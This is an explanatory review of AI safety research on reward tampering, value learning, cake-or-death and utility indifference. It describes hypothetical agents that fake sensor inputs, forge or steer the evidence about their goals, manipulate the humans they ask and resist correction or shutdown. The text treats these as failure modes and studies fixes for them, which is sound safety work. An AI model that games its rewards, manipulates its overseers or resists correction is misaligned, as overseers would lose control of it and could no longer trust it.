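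In a simpler variant, Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter and trained the agent on a frozen copy of the reward estimates it had learned at the start. In five of the seven tasks, this agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward. A reward function that later experience couldn't alter was therefore often sufficient, as Dewey's argument would suggest. But performance collapsed where the frozen estimates contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance dropped sharply.

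The method needs some initial experience that contains no hacking. For the grid worlds, this experience came from versions with the exploit removed. In a box-moving grid world, 300 training steps on such data were enough for every run to avoid the hack. Without any such data, the method did no better than the ordinary learner. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences, a problem similar to the change-considering agent's trouble with rocks.

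### Protecting the reward function's inputs

Current-reward-function optimisation does not stop an agent from feeding false observations to its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and illustrate it with a separate grid. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and earns points for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square, and the fake stays in the same position in its view as it moves. An agent that maximises observed reward fills all four positions with fakes and goes to stand by the goal area.

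One remedy, which amounts to Dewey's proposal, is to let the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent for following that rule and nothing else. On their grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. They point out that anyone who could write that function could more easily program the behaviour directly. The hard part is writing a function that recognises a finished task however the agent gets there.

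The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input, and observations affect reward only by informing those beliefs. An agent that fakes its view still needs to predict what it will see later, including after the fakes are removed. On this grid, trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. Representing the diamonds' true positions therefore helps a model trained to predict observations, and the reward function can search the model for those positions.

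This works only if the reward function can read the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would reward the opposite behaviour under the other. Further training could therefore change what the reward function encourages, so a change-considering agent may try to protect its predictive model from that training. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere, and Everitt and colleagues suggest combining it with belief-based rewards to deal with both kinds of tampering. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because beliefs cannot contain information that the history lacks.

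Opryshko and colleagues found this dependence on the agent's model in a task where the agent waters tomatoes and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their filter prevented the hack only when they supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes and used it to score the copies.

### Writing the function and correcting it

All these protections are useful only if the utility function is a good one. The designers of a utility maximiser have to define its goal explicitly, whereas a reinforcement learner's supervisors can reward whatever satisfies them. Everitt and Hutter think such a definition may be difficult to write for a goal as vague as making humans happy. The function must also take the agent's own representation of the world as its input, and if that representation is a neural network, the designers may not know which part of it stands for a human. Hibbard cites a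 survey of the psychological literature which concludes that people cannot accurately write down their own values. He compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of text did better than rules written by expert linguists.

A fixed utility function also keeps its designers' mistakes. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly without following the track. Opryshko and colleagues say their filter would not stop this if the agent already estimated that the boosts were valuable.

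An agent that plans ahead has a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in its utility function. Suppose the change-considering agent can keep two rocks in the goal area for another 50 steps. By its present function, avoiding the user is worth 100 points and visiting the user is worth about zero, because it would be corrected and would then clear the rocks away. By that standard, a correction is as harmful as sabotage, so the agent resists its designers for the same reason it refused to rewrite itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent also resists being switched off whenever continuing is worth more to it.

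A change-ignoring agent accepts correction, but it is equally indifferent to accidental damage to its reward function. In 2016 Everitt, Filan and colleagues considered this indifference a fault because such an agent might wreck its own circuitry. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues presented it as a design option for cases where letting the user change the function matters more than protecting it.

Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent would try to avoid learning if its designers, instead of writing the utility function themselves, had it replace U with a better estimate after each piece of evidence. In the extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn. In the example of the supervisor who nods or frowns at a diamond, the agent gives probability 0.7 to diamonds and 0.3 to rocks, so by its present estimate a load of diamonds is worth 0.7 and a load of rocks 0.3. If it looks at the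 supervisor, it will load diamonds after a nod, with probability 0.75, and rocks after a frown, with probability 0.25. By the present estimate, looking is worth 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is less than the 0.70 it gets by loading diamonds without looking. Looking was worth 0.81 when the agent scored each load by the probabilities it would have after seeing the response.

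## How does a value learner decide, and when has it no reason to tamper?

An agent that scores its plans by its present beliefs about the goal may prefer not to learn more about it, as the agent that avoided looking at its supervisor did. The value learner of *Learning What to Value* scores each possible future by the beliefs it would hold at the end of it. Dewey's third equation gives the rule:

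aₖ = arg maxₐ Σ P₁(z | h, a) Σ P₂(U | z) U(z)

The outer sum runs over every complete history z that begins with the history so far, h, and the action a. The inner sum runs over every utility function U in the pool. P₁(z | h, a) is the agent's forecast, as in the two earlier equations. P₂(U | z) is the probability that U is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in z. U(z) is the value that U assigns to z.

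To value an action, the agent works out what it would believe about its goal by the end of each possible future, and uses those beliefs as weights to average the values that the pool assigns to that future. It then averages the results across futures, weighting each by its probability. The rule has no separate term for reward. A sensor reading may still appear in z, but it affects the choice only if it serves as evidence in P₁ or P₂ or some U in the pool assigns value to it.

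Experience can correct P₁, because a bad forecast eventually conflicts with what the agent observes. P₂ has no such check, because the agent never observes the correct utility function, only evidence about it, and P₂ determines how the agent interprets that evidence.

### Why the later beliefs count

Suppose a drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Its pool contains two utility functions. One assigns 1 to a delivery at home and 0 to a delivery at work, and the other does the reverse. The drone gives each a probability of 0.5. It can ask the customer where to go, but the battery use and delay reduce utility by 0.1.

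If the drone scores the future by its present beliefs, a sandwich is worth 0.5 in either place, whatever the customer answers. Asking would lower the total to 0.4, so the drone would pick a place at random and fly there. Under Dewey's rule, asking leads to histories in which the drone knows the answer. If the customer says "home", P₂ gives probability 1 to the function that values a home delivery, and delivering there is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The same holds for "work". Asking is therefore worth 0.9, and guessing is worth 0.5.

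Scoring by later beliefs also lets an agent respond to a correction before it arrives. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter described an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but whose estimate of its reward function does not yet reflect this. If the agent uses its present estimate, it is likely to steal until people notice and correct it, whereas if it uses the estimate it expects to have after the correction, it may never steal.

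Other choices of beliefs cause problems. *Reward function learning the value function* shows this with a household robot that gives equal probability to two goals, cooking and washing. If the goal is cooking, cooking the two pizzas is worth 1 in total. If it is washing, cleaning up a mud splatter is worth 0.5. Each turn subtracts 0.05. In one layout, entering the pizza room settles the goal as cooking, and entering the muddy room settles it as washing. The best plan under the robot's starting beliefs is to do both jobs, for a value of 0.6. But once the robot has cooked the pizzas, it is certain that the goal is cooking, so it leaves the mud and switches itself off. That outcome is worth only 0.45 under the starting beliefs. A robot that foresaw this would have a reason to stop its later self from changing the plan.

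In another layout, the robot can set its goal with levers, and it scores each job by what it believes while doing it. This robot is consistent over time but behaves absurdly. It sets the goal to cooking, cooks, resets the goal to washing and washes, for a total of 1.05. Dewey's rule prevents this by scoring the whole history with the robot's final beliefs. But the robot can still choose its own goal. Its best plan is now to cook the pizzas and then set the goal to cooking, which is worth 0.8.

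### Many utility functions make one

Once the designers have fixed the pool and P₂, the inner sum in Dewey's rule gives a single number for each history:

W(z) = Σ P₂(U | z) U(z)

W is therefore a utility function over histories, and the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with W as its fixed utility function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) takes the same step for agents that learn a reward function. In the sandwich example, W assigns 0.9 to asking, hearing "home" and flying there. It assigns 0.5 to flying home without asking, and −0.1 to hearing "home" and flying to the office.

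The argument against rewriting a fixed utility function therefore also applies to the value learner, which has no reason to replace its pool or its P₂. Its beliefs about its goal change, but W stays fixed and already accounts for every change of belief that evidence could cause. So the value learner has no reason to block learning either, unlike an agent that adopts a new utility function after each observation.

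The same step makes value learning look less novel, because a designer who could write W down directly would get an identical agent without the pool. The pool and P₂ indirectly specify a W that would be too complicated to write out, and nothing so far ensures that this W is a good one.

Everitt and Hutter give an example in which a value learner behaves exactly like a reinforcement learner. Their agent sees a reward r in a state s and takes r to be the true utility of s, so it discards every utility function that assigns any other number to s. The remaining functions all assign r to s, so their weighted average, W, equals the observed reward r whatever the prior was.

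Whether an agent can steer what it learns depends on how P₂ is related to P₁. We can't tell from W alone, as Armstrong and colleagues note about their version of W.

### The derivation

Suppose that a single joint distribution, P, covers both histories and utility functions, and that the agent gets its forecasts and its beliefs about the goal from it. Suppose also that the correct utility function does not depend on the agent's policy, π. The value of a policy is then

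V(π) = Σ P(z | π) Σ P(U | z) U(z)

= Σ Σ P(z, U | π) U(z)

= Σ P(U) Σ P(z | U, π) U(z)

with the sums running over all histories z and all utility functions U in the pool.

The first line is Dewey's rule applied to a whole policy. The second multiplies the probability of a history by the probability of U given that history, which gives their joint probability. This is valid because P(U | z) is the same whichever policy produced z. The policy chooses actions from the history alone, so the chance that it takes the actions in z does not depend on which U is correct, and that chance cancels out of Bayes' rule. The third line factors the joint probability the other way, into the probability of U and the probability of the history given U. The correct U does not depend on the policy, so its probability is the prior, P(U).

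The value of a policy is a weighted average over the pool of utility functions. Each function contributes its expected value under that policy if it is the correct one, weighted by its prior probability. The agent can't change these weights, so it can't gain by making an easily satisfied utility function look more probable. A policy can change only how well the agent serves each utility function in the case where that function is correct. The same derivation applies later in the agent's life, with its current probabilities as the weights.

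Dewey notes in a footnote that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability cannot deliberately raise the probability of a utility function. Armstrong and colleagues derive a similar property for what they call "uninfluenceable" learning, which only discovers facts about the environment. The formula for V(π) also shows how this affects the agent's choices, because it includes the utility the agent expects as well as its beliefs.

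Evidence still matters, because it lets the agent act differently depending on which utility function is correct. Suppose the agent can read either a true answer or an altered one, and the alteration depends only on the true answer and on chance. If the agent reads the true answer, it can make the same alteration in its own calculations, so it can do anything it could have done after reading the altered one. The best plan with the true answer is therefore at least as good as the best plan with the altered answer. Everitt and Hutter appeal here to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that modifying a signal cannot make it more informative.

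In their example, a person who opens a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes learns nothing about what is inside. Everitt and Hutter later stated the general principle that if a Bayesian agent could arrange to receive a particular stream of data with certainty, that data would not change its beliefs.

### Tea or coffee

An agent is about to serve one drink to a guest. Tea is worth 4 if the guest wants tea, coffee is worth 10 if the guest wants coffee, and the wrong drink is worth 0. The agent believes the guest wants tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2. It can ask the guest, who will answer truthfully in writing, or it can forge an answer that reads "coffee".

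If the agent asks, it serves the right drink whether the answer is tea or coffee, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. If it doesn't ask, tea is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and coffee 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it serves tea. An agent that forges the answer and knows the forgery carries no information also serves tea, so its expected utility is 2 points lower than if it had received the true answer.

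Now suppose the agent believes whatever is written. It predicts that it will read "coffee", become certain the guest wants coffee, and serve a coffee worth 10.

| Plan | Drink served | Value by the agent's own calculation | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | The one the guest names | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Serve without asking | Tea | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Forge "coffee", knowing it carries no information | Tea | 3.2 | 3.2 |
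| Forge "coffee" and take it at face value | Coffee | 10 | 2 |

The value of 10 comes from combining two beliefs. The agent is certain that the answer it forges will read "coffee", and certain that this answer means the guest wants coffee. Together, these beliefs imply that the guest is certain to want coffee if the agent forges the answer, although the agent's prior probability that the guest wants coffee is 0.2. No single joint distribution can contain both beliefs unless forging the answer changes what the guest wants. But an agent can easily hold both if one component makes its forecasts and another interprets the evidence.

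The credulous agent forges the answer that points to the more valuable goal, which is coffee. Forging "tea" would look worth only 4, less than the 5.2 it expects from asking. A partly credulous agent can also prefer forging to asking. If the forged answer raises its probability for coffee to p, the forgery looks worth 10p, which is more than 5.2 once p is above 0.52.

An agent that knows about tampering loses less expected value if the tampering destroys only part of the information. Suppose a device changes half of all "tea" answers to "coffee" and the agent knows this. With probability 0.4 the agent reads "tea" and serves tea, worth 4. With probability 0.6 it reads "coffee", and the chance that the guest wants coffee is then one in three. Serving coffee is still better, with an expected value of 3.33 against 2.67 for tea. The total expected value is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 3.6, which is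 between the values of an honest answer and no answer.

Everitt and Hutter describe a similar case, in which a chess-playing agent has two possible utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. One, with prior probability 2/3, assigns −1 to losing, and the other, with prior probability 1/3, assigns +1. The agent trusts its reward sensor, so its best plan is to lose the game and fix the sensor at 1. Only the function that rewards losing could explain a reward of 1 in a lost game, so the agent would become certain of that function. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from this plan, although losing is worth −1/3 under the prior.

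Everitt and Hutter's solution is to compare the agent's two sources of belief about reward. When the agent has rigged the sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. Under its beliefs about utility, a reward of 1 in a lost game has a probability of only 1/3. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities match for every possible reward in every state the action might lead to, so no list of forbidden kinds of tampering is needed. Everitt and Hutter prove that for an agent that follows this rule, the value of an action is again an average over the pool, weighted by the prior.

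### What the result requires

The conclusion that a value learner cannot gain by corrupting its evidence depends on five conditions.

- One joint distribution supplies both the forecasts and the beliefs about the goal.
- The agent cannot alter which utility function is correct.
- The likelihood recognises tampering, so the agent does not read an altered message as a genuine one.
- No utility function in the pool values the evidence itself.
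- Altering the channel that carries the evidence has no side benefit.

Designers have practical reasons to give up the single joint distribution. Everitt and Hutter observe that building a system from separate components is convenient and that full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable. A system might combine a detailed model of the world with a simple program that estimates the goal from people's feedback. The system could then use its model to predict that a forged message will make the program estimate the wrong goal, as happens in the last row of the table. Everitt and Hutter add that a self-improving agent is likely to increase its own intelligence without improving the component that estimates its goal, which would widen the gap between the two.

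If the agent can alter the goal, corruption may be worthwhile even when the agent makes no mistake about the evidence. Suppose the correct utility function depends on what the guest wants when the drink arrives, and the agent can talk any guest into wanting coffee. Persuasion is then worth 10. If the correct function instead depends on what the guest wanted beforehand, persuasion doesn't make coffee worth any more. The designers have to decide which of these preferences the agent is trying to learn. London and Mohseni use the term act-state independence for the general condition that the agent's actions don't affect the facts that determine the correct utility function.

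Even if its joint distribution is coherent and its goal is fixed, an agent can corrupt its evidence unintentionally when its likelihood is wrong. Suppose a button always prints "coffee", but the agent believes it prints what the guest really wants. The agent therefore expects "coffee" with probability only 0.2 and values pressing the button at 5.2, the same as asking. If asking lowers utility by 0.1 and pressing the button doesn't, the agent presses the button, serves coffee and gets an expected utility of 2.

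Some types of evidence can make this kind of mistake hard to correct. An agent whose only evidence is a reward signal cannot distinguish a state with high true utility from one in which something has corrupted the signal. Everitt and Hutter warn that a Bayesian agent may therefore come to prefer corrupted states, even if it has no incentive to corrupt its data. They recommend evidence that also covers situations other than the present one, such as a human's comparison of two past events, because the agent can then check one source against another.

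A utility function that values the evidence itself would bring back the incentive to tamper. Suppose the pool includes a function, with prior w, that assigns a value M to any history in which the written answer reads "coffee", whatever the guest drinks. The remaining probability is divided between the other two functions as before. Suppose also that an honest answer would read "coffee" one time in five, whichever function is correct. Forging then gains 0.8wM from the new function and loses 2(1 − w) on the drinks. Forging is worthwhile if M is greater than about 250 when w is 0.01, or greater than 22.5 when w is 0.1.

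Evidence may never rule out such a function. Everitt and Hutter consider one that equals the reported reward. It fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. They think its prior probability might be too small to matter. The problem does not arise if no function in the pool depends on the state of the sensor, because then no weighted average of them does either.

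An agent may also tamper for a side benefit that has nothing to do with what it believes. Suppose the guest's answer arrives over an intercom that uses the socket a second kettle needs. Unplugging the intercom loses the agent information worth 2 points, so the agent will unplug it if the second kettle is worth more than that. Everitt and Hutter call this an indirect incentive to corrupt data, as opposed to a direct incentive to mislead the component that estimates the goal. To distinguish the two, they ask how the agent would value a policy that led to the same actions and observations but different data about the goal. They consider an indirect incentive dangerous mainly when the corrupted data leads to more of the same behaviour.

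Even when all five conditions hold, the agent may have no reason to protect its evidence. In this example, the channel has no further use once the guest has answered, so the agent is indifferent to whether it still works.

### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their causal diagrams. Their direct learner, the agent that went straight to the user in the rocks-and-diamonds world, tries to maximise the reward function the user intends. Its actions can influence the data the user provides, but no arrow leads from its actions to the intended function. The agent therefore cannot tamper with the function it is trying to maximise, although this leaves open what it will do to the data.

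The answer depends on three assumptions adapted from their analysis of current-reward-function agents.

- The data is private to the agent, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The data carries no information about how the world will develop, so it can inform the agent only about the intended reward function.
- Rewards do not depend on the data.

Every chain of arrows from the data to a reward must then pass through one of the agent's later actions, so the data can increase reward only by helping the agent choose those actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only reason a direct learner can have to influence the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

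The assumption about rewards corresponds to having no utility function that values the evidence, and privacy excludes some of the side benefits. The diagram has no arrow from the actions to the intended reward function, so the agent cannot control the goal. Arrows show only which things can influence which, so the diagram does not show whether the agent reads the data correctly. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate difficulty. Because the agent never observes the intended reward function, it cannot learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to specify it. They cite a suggestion to derive the likelihood from the assumption that users act roughly rationally when pursuing the task. But such a likelihood does not describe data the agent has tampered with, which need not resemble anyone's rational behaviour.

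Their conclusion also leaves the agent free to seek more information by unwelcome means, such as a forceful interrogation of the user.

Everitt and colleagues also warn of an easy programming mistake, which is to make a best guess at the intended reward function from the data so far and then use that guess to score simulated futures. An agent programmed this way ignores how its goal will change, like the drone that had no reason to ask for an address. A correct program must work out what the agent would learn in each simulated future and score that future accordingly. They suggest that in practice this could be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm whose reward function is inferred from predicted future data. The agent must make that inference with its current method, so that it gains nothing by altering the method later.

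### What Dewey left to the designers

*Learning What to Value* mainly claims that a value learner can come to maximise any utility function, even if it doesn't know the function at first, but only if its designers tell it what counts as evidence. The designers must supply this information through P₂ in the equation.

This is a large omission, because the equation allows any P₂, including one that treats forged answers as genuine. Comparing agent designs, Everitt and Hutter rate reinforcement learners as easy to control but prone to wireheading, and fixed utility functions as the reverse. They rate value learning as "depends" on both counts. They also count Dewey's proposal among those that had so far been speculative or vague.

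Designers also cannot safely choose P₂ on its own, even by writing a natural-seeming rule such as "if the guest writes 'coffee', the guest wants coffee". To get a P₂ that fits the agent's forecasts, they have to specify a prior over the pool and a likelihood for every kind of evidence, including evidence that the agent has altered, and then derive P₂ from these using Bayes' rule.

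## How can a value learner still manipulate its evidence?

In a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, Dewey claims that an agent whose P obeys the axioms of probability cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function. This is a theorem if P is a single distribution over both histories and utility functions. But Dewey's rule contains two probability terms, the forecast P₁ and the posterior P₂, and the agent can sometimes purposefully shift the probability of a utility function even if each term obeys the axioms on its own.

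Suppose the agent is considering an action a. The probability it should expect to give to U at the end of its life is

Σ P₁(z | h, a) P₂(U | z)

where the sum runs over every complete history z. The axioms require P₁ to add up to 1 over the histories that could follow a, and P₂ to add up to 1 over the pool after each history. Neither requirement compares one action with another. A designer can therefore write a P₂ that is a proper distribution after every history, and the sum can still be high for one action and low for another. The agent that forged a note reading "coffee" and then believed it raised its expected probability for coffee from 0.2 to 1 in this way, although its probabilities added up to 1 at every step.

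### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch to work out how such an agent would behave. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One gives 1 point of utility for each cake the agent bakes, and the other gives 1 point for each person it kills. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which utility function is correct without losing any utility, and it will fully believe the answer.

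An agent that scores the future by its present beliefs won't ask whether to bake a cake or kill three people. Under those beliefs, the cake is worth 0.5 and the three deaths are worth 1.5. If the agent asks, it will bake after one answer and kill after the other, for an average of (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. If it kills without asking, it gets 1.5. Armstrong calls this the naive problem, and it is why the drone didn't ask for an address. Scoring by later beliefs corrects the mistake. The cake is then worth 1 after the answer "cake", and the deaths are worth 3 after the answer "death", so asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. This calculation appears in an earlier blog post, *Cake, or death!*.

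A second problem remains after the correction. Suppose the agent knows that the programmer will answer "cake", but updates its probabilities for the two utility functions only when it hears an answer. If it asks, it will become certain that cake is right and bake one, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly split between the two goals and kill three people, for a value of 1.5. So it doesn't ask, because it can predict how the answer would change its probabilities.

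The same agent can also be too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 units of utility and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 units to make sure someone told it "cake".

People reason like this, though no one would design an agent to do so on purpose. In the discussion under a follow-up post, *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, one contributor describes a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie if he asked. He thinks taking one is wrong only once she has actually said no, so he takes it without asking.

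An agent with a good model of people would have subtler options than staying silent. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words. It could also exploit inconsistencies in people's judgments. Many people react differently to pulling a lever to divert a train onto one person than to pushing one person in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple examples could ask about whichever case produces the answer it prefers.

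### Conserving expected ethics

Armstrong's first repair is a condition on how the agent's probabilities may change. Let C(u) be the statement that u is the correct utility function. For every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

The left side is the probability the agent expects to give to u after taking action a, and the right side is the probability it gives to u now. He calls this conservation of expected ethics, after the conservation of expected evidence that holds for any Bayesian agent. In the 2014 follow-up post, the condition instead compares any two actions, on the grounds that doing nothing is just another action.

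The condition still allows the agent to learn. If it considers the two answers equally likely, asking can move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1. But an agent that already knows the programmer would say "cake" must give cake a probability of 1 before asking. It then bakes a cake whether or not it asks, so asking and not asking are both worth 1.

A reader of *Cake, or death!* reached the same result by redefining the possible worlds. In the example's three worlds, the agent asks and hears "cake", asks and hears "death", or doesn't ask. If each world also specified what the programmer would say if asked, the agent could learn which world it was in without asking. Knowing the answer in advance would then give it ordinary evidence about its goal.

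### Statements that mix facts and values

The first repair fails when a statement links what is right to what is easy. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard one. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. If it considers cakes and deaths equally likely to be right, it will make three of whichever is easier, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

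Now suppose the agent can predict that a reliable source would tell it that the right option is the hard one. If it listened and then learned which option is hard, it would make one unit of that option, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to listen. Yet the condition still holds, because cakes and deaths are interchangeable in this example and the agent expects to give each goal a probability of 0.5 whether or not it listens.

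What listening changes is the link between the goal and the facts. If cake turns out to be easy, an agent that listened will give cake a probability of 0, and one that didn't will give it 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that can predict the statement must now believe it before hearing it. Refusing to listen no longer helps, because the agent will choose the hard option anyway.

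| What the agent expects | Value of asking or listening | Value of not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer, scored by present beliefs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either answer, scored by later beliefs | 2 | 1.5 |
| "Cake", but its probabilities ignore this | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Cake", and its probabilities reflect this | 1 | 1 |
| "The hard one is right", but its probabilities ignore this | 1 | 1.5 |
| "The hard one is right", and its probabilities reflect this | 1 | 1 |

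In the follow-up post's version, which uses different numbers, the statement cuts the agent's expected utility from 0.275 to at most 0.1. Some readers doubted that this was a new problem, since bad news lowers anyone's expectations. An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't avoid bad news, because its prospects are just as poor if it never hears it. The reply was that this is true of ordinary Bayesian agents but not of agents that update their values by a separate rule, because for them hearing the news itself makes things worse. Both sides are right about the kind of agent they have in mind. If a coherent agent thought it equally likely to hear that the easy option was right or that the hard one was, listening would be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and it would listen.

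Taken literally, the stronger condition also rules out sensible agents. Let h be the fact that a guest's note reads "coffee". h is strong evidence that the guest wants coffee if the guest wrote the note, but no evidence if the agent forged it. The probability that a sensible agent assigns to the guest wanting coffee, given h, therefore depends on what the agent did, which violates the condition. The follow-up post avoids this problem by limiting h to events that don't depend on the actions being compared. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that some such restriction may be necessary.

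He doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition. One idea is to start with rough probabilities for values and facts and adjust them until the equations hold, but it is unclear whether this works in general or whether a few extreme values could distort the result. He thinks it may be wise to make the agent actively want to learn its values, at least at first. Such an agent would sometimes avoid learning, for example from someone likely to contradict what it has heard, because that person could make it "unlearn" some of its values. But he argues that designers who start from his conditions could estimate this effect precisely and balance it against the benefits.

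### Compensating an agent for a change of values

In Armstrong's alternative, the agent has one utility function at a time instead of probabilities over several, and its programmers can replace that function. To stop the agent from resisting or encouraging a replacement, they adjust its utility by a constant that cancels out whatever it would gain or lose.

The idea grew out of work on off switches. An agent that knows about its off switch has reason to take control of it. Telling the agent that nobody will ever press the switch would give a very capable system a false belief, with unpredictable results. In 2010 Armstrong proposed instead changing the agent's values so that it assigns the same utility to being switched off as to carrying on.

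For a change of values, let u be the old utility function and v the new one. The signal to switch passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the event that the device blocks it. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

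plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The second term takes away what the agent expects to achieve under v, and the third gives it what it would have expected under u if the device had blocked the change.

Suppose a baking robot's utility is the number of cakes it makes, and it expects to make 3 more. Its owners want to switch it to counting loaves, and it would then expect to bake 20. After the switch, its utility is the number of loaves, minus 20, plus 3. This averages 3, the same as it expected before, so it has no reason to hide from its owners or hurry them. The constants don't affect which action is best, so after the switch it bakes as many loaves as it can. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on its original utility u before the change and purely on its new utility v afterwards, provided that the utilities it can produce are bounded.

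Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply a general form of this to a robot that creates its own evidence. At the door of a concert, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges to be adults. Later, at the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a visitor is an adult two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification. Staff check one visitor in a hundred, correct any mistake and deduct a point from the robot.

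If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, it earns about 0.50 points per visitor over the evening. If it gives everyone a wristband, it earns 0.99, because it can then sell nearly everyone a drink. A compensating term between the two jobs removes this incentive by subtracting what the robot expects to earn at the bar. Extra wristbands then no longer raise its total, so it goes back to giving them only to people who look like adults.

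### What indifference costs

Before the change, the agent plans as if the device will block the signal, however unlikely that is. Suppose the baking robot can make 3 cakes today, or wait for a larger oven and make 5 tomorrow, and it knows that its owners will switch it to baking loaves tonight. It waits, so it never bakes any cakes. It would also throw out all the flour it will need for its loaves if doing so gained it a hundredth of a cake now. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent agent must be willing to sacrifice its future values in this way, though he grants that this may be undesirable.

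Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the correction mechanism working. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) proves this for a related design, in which the programmers compensate the agent for being shut down. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines and could make them stop safely when someone presses its shutdown button. It will not do this if doing so would set back its ordinary goal even slightly, however bad the outcome if the machines keep running. Armstrong and his three co-authors write there that his own version avoids this fault, but in his own paper he lists a lack of motivation to preserve the updating machinery among the open issues, and thinks a small tweak might resolve it.

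The compensating term may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of the expected new reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the term. But ε has to be very small. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young raises the robot's expected fines by 1/300 of a point and its expected earnings at the bar by 297/300. If ε is more than 1/297, or about 0.003, the robot will again give wristbands to everyone.

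Soares and colleagues found a stranger failure in their design. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Simply watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The design compensates the agent for a shutdown with the value it expects if the button isn't pressed. Once the arm is in place, an unpressed button means heads, so that value is 10. Building the arm therefore looks worth 10 to the agent, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

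This happens because the compensation depends only on the agent's action. If the programmers based it on how the coin had actually landed, it would be 0 after tails, and the agent would gain nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave the details to later work.

The subtracted term also causes problems. *Utility indifference* describes a version whose offset subtracts the new utility function, and reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein has led people to consider this version flawed. In the baking example, the terms cancel only if the estimate of 20 loaves is right on average. If a separate program computed the estimate and the robot could make it return 10, the robot would gain 10 points by manipulating its compensation, much as a value learner might manipulate its evidence.

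Even if these problems could be fixed, an indifferent agent only tolerates new values and doesn't look for them. It would not ask the programmer about cake or death if asking had any downside.

### Treating reward as evidence

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter return to an agent that assigns probabilities to utility functions, and try to ensure a form of conservation by limiting its actions. In their approach, called value reinforcement learning, people supply a reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent treats it as evidence about the correct utility function.

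The agent takes one action, a, which leads to a state of the world, s. A person looks at the state and gives an inner reward equal to its true utility. The agent's sensor may alter this reward, and the agent sees only the result, the observed reward r. How the sensor alters the reward is part of the state, so the agent can change that too.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B contains its forecasts: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C contains its beliefs about utility, starting from a prior C(u) over the pool. The agent takes the observed reward at face value, so it gives r a probability of 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise, and updates by Bayes' rule to get C(u | s, r). The value of an action is then

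V(a) = Σ B(s | a) Σ B(r | s) Σ C(u | s, r) u(s)

with the sums running over states, rewards and utility functions in turn.

This is the value learner that behaves exactly like a reinforcement learner. Only functions with u(s) = r survive the update, so the innermost sum equals r, which leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) Σ B(r | s) r

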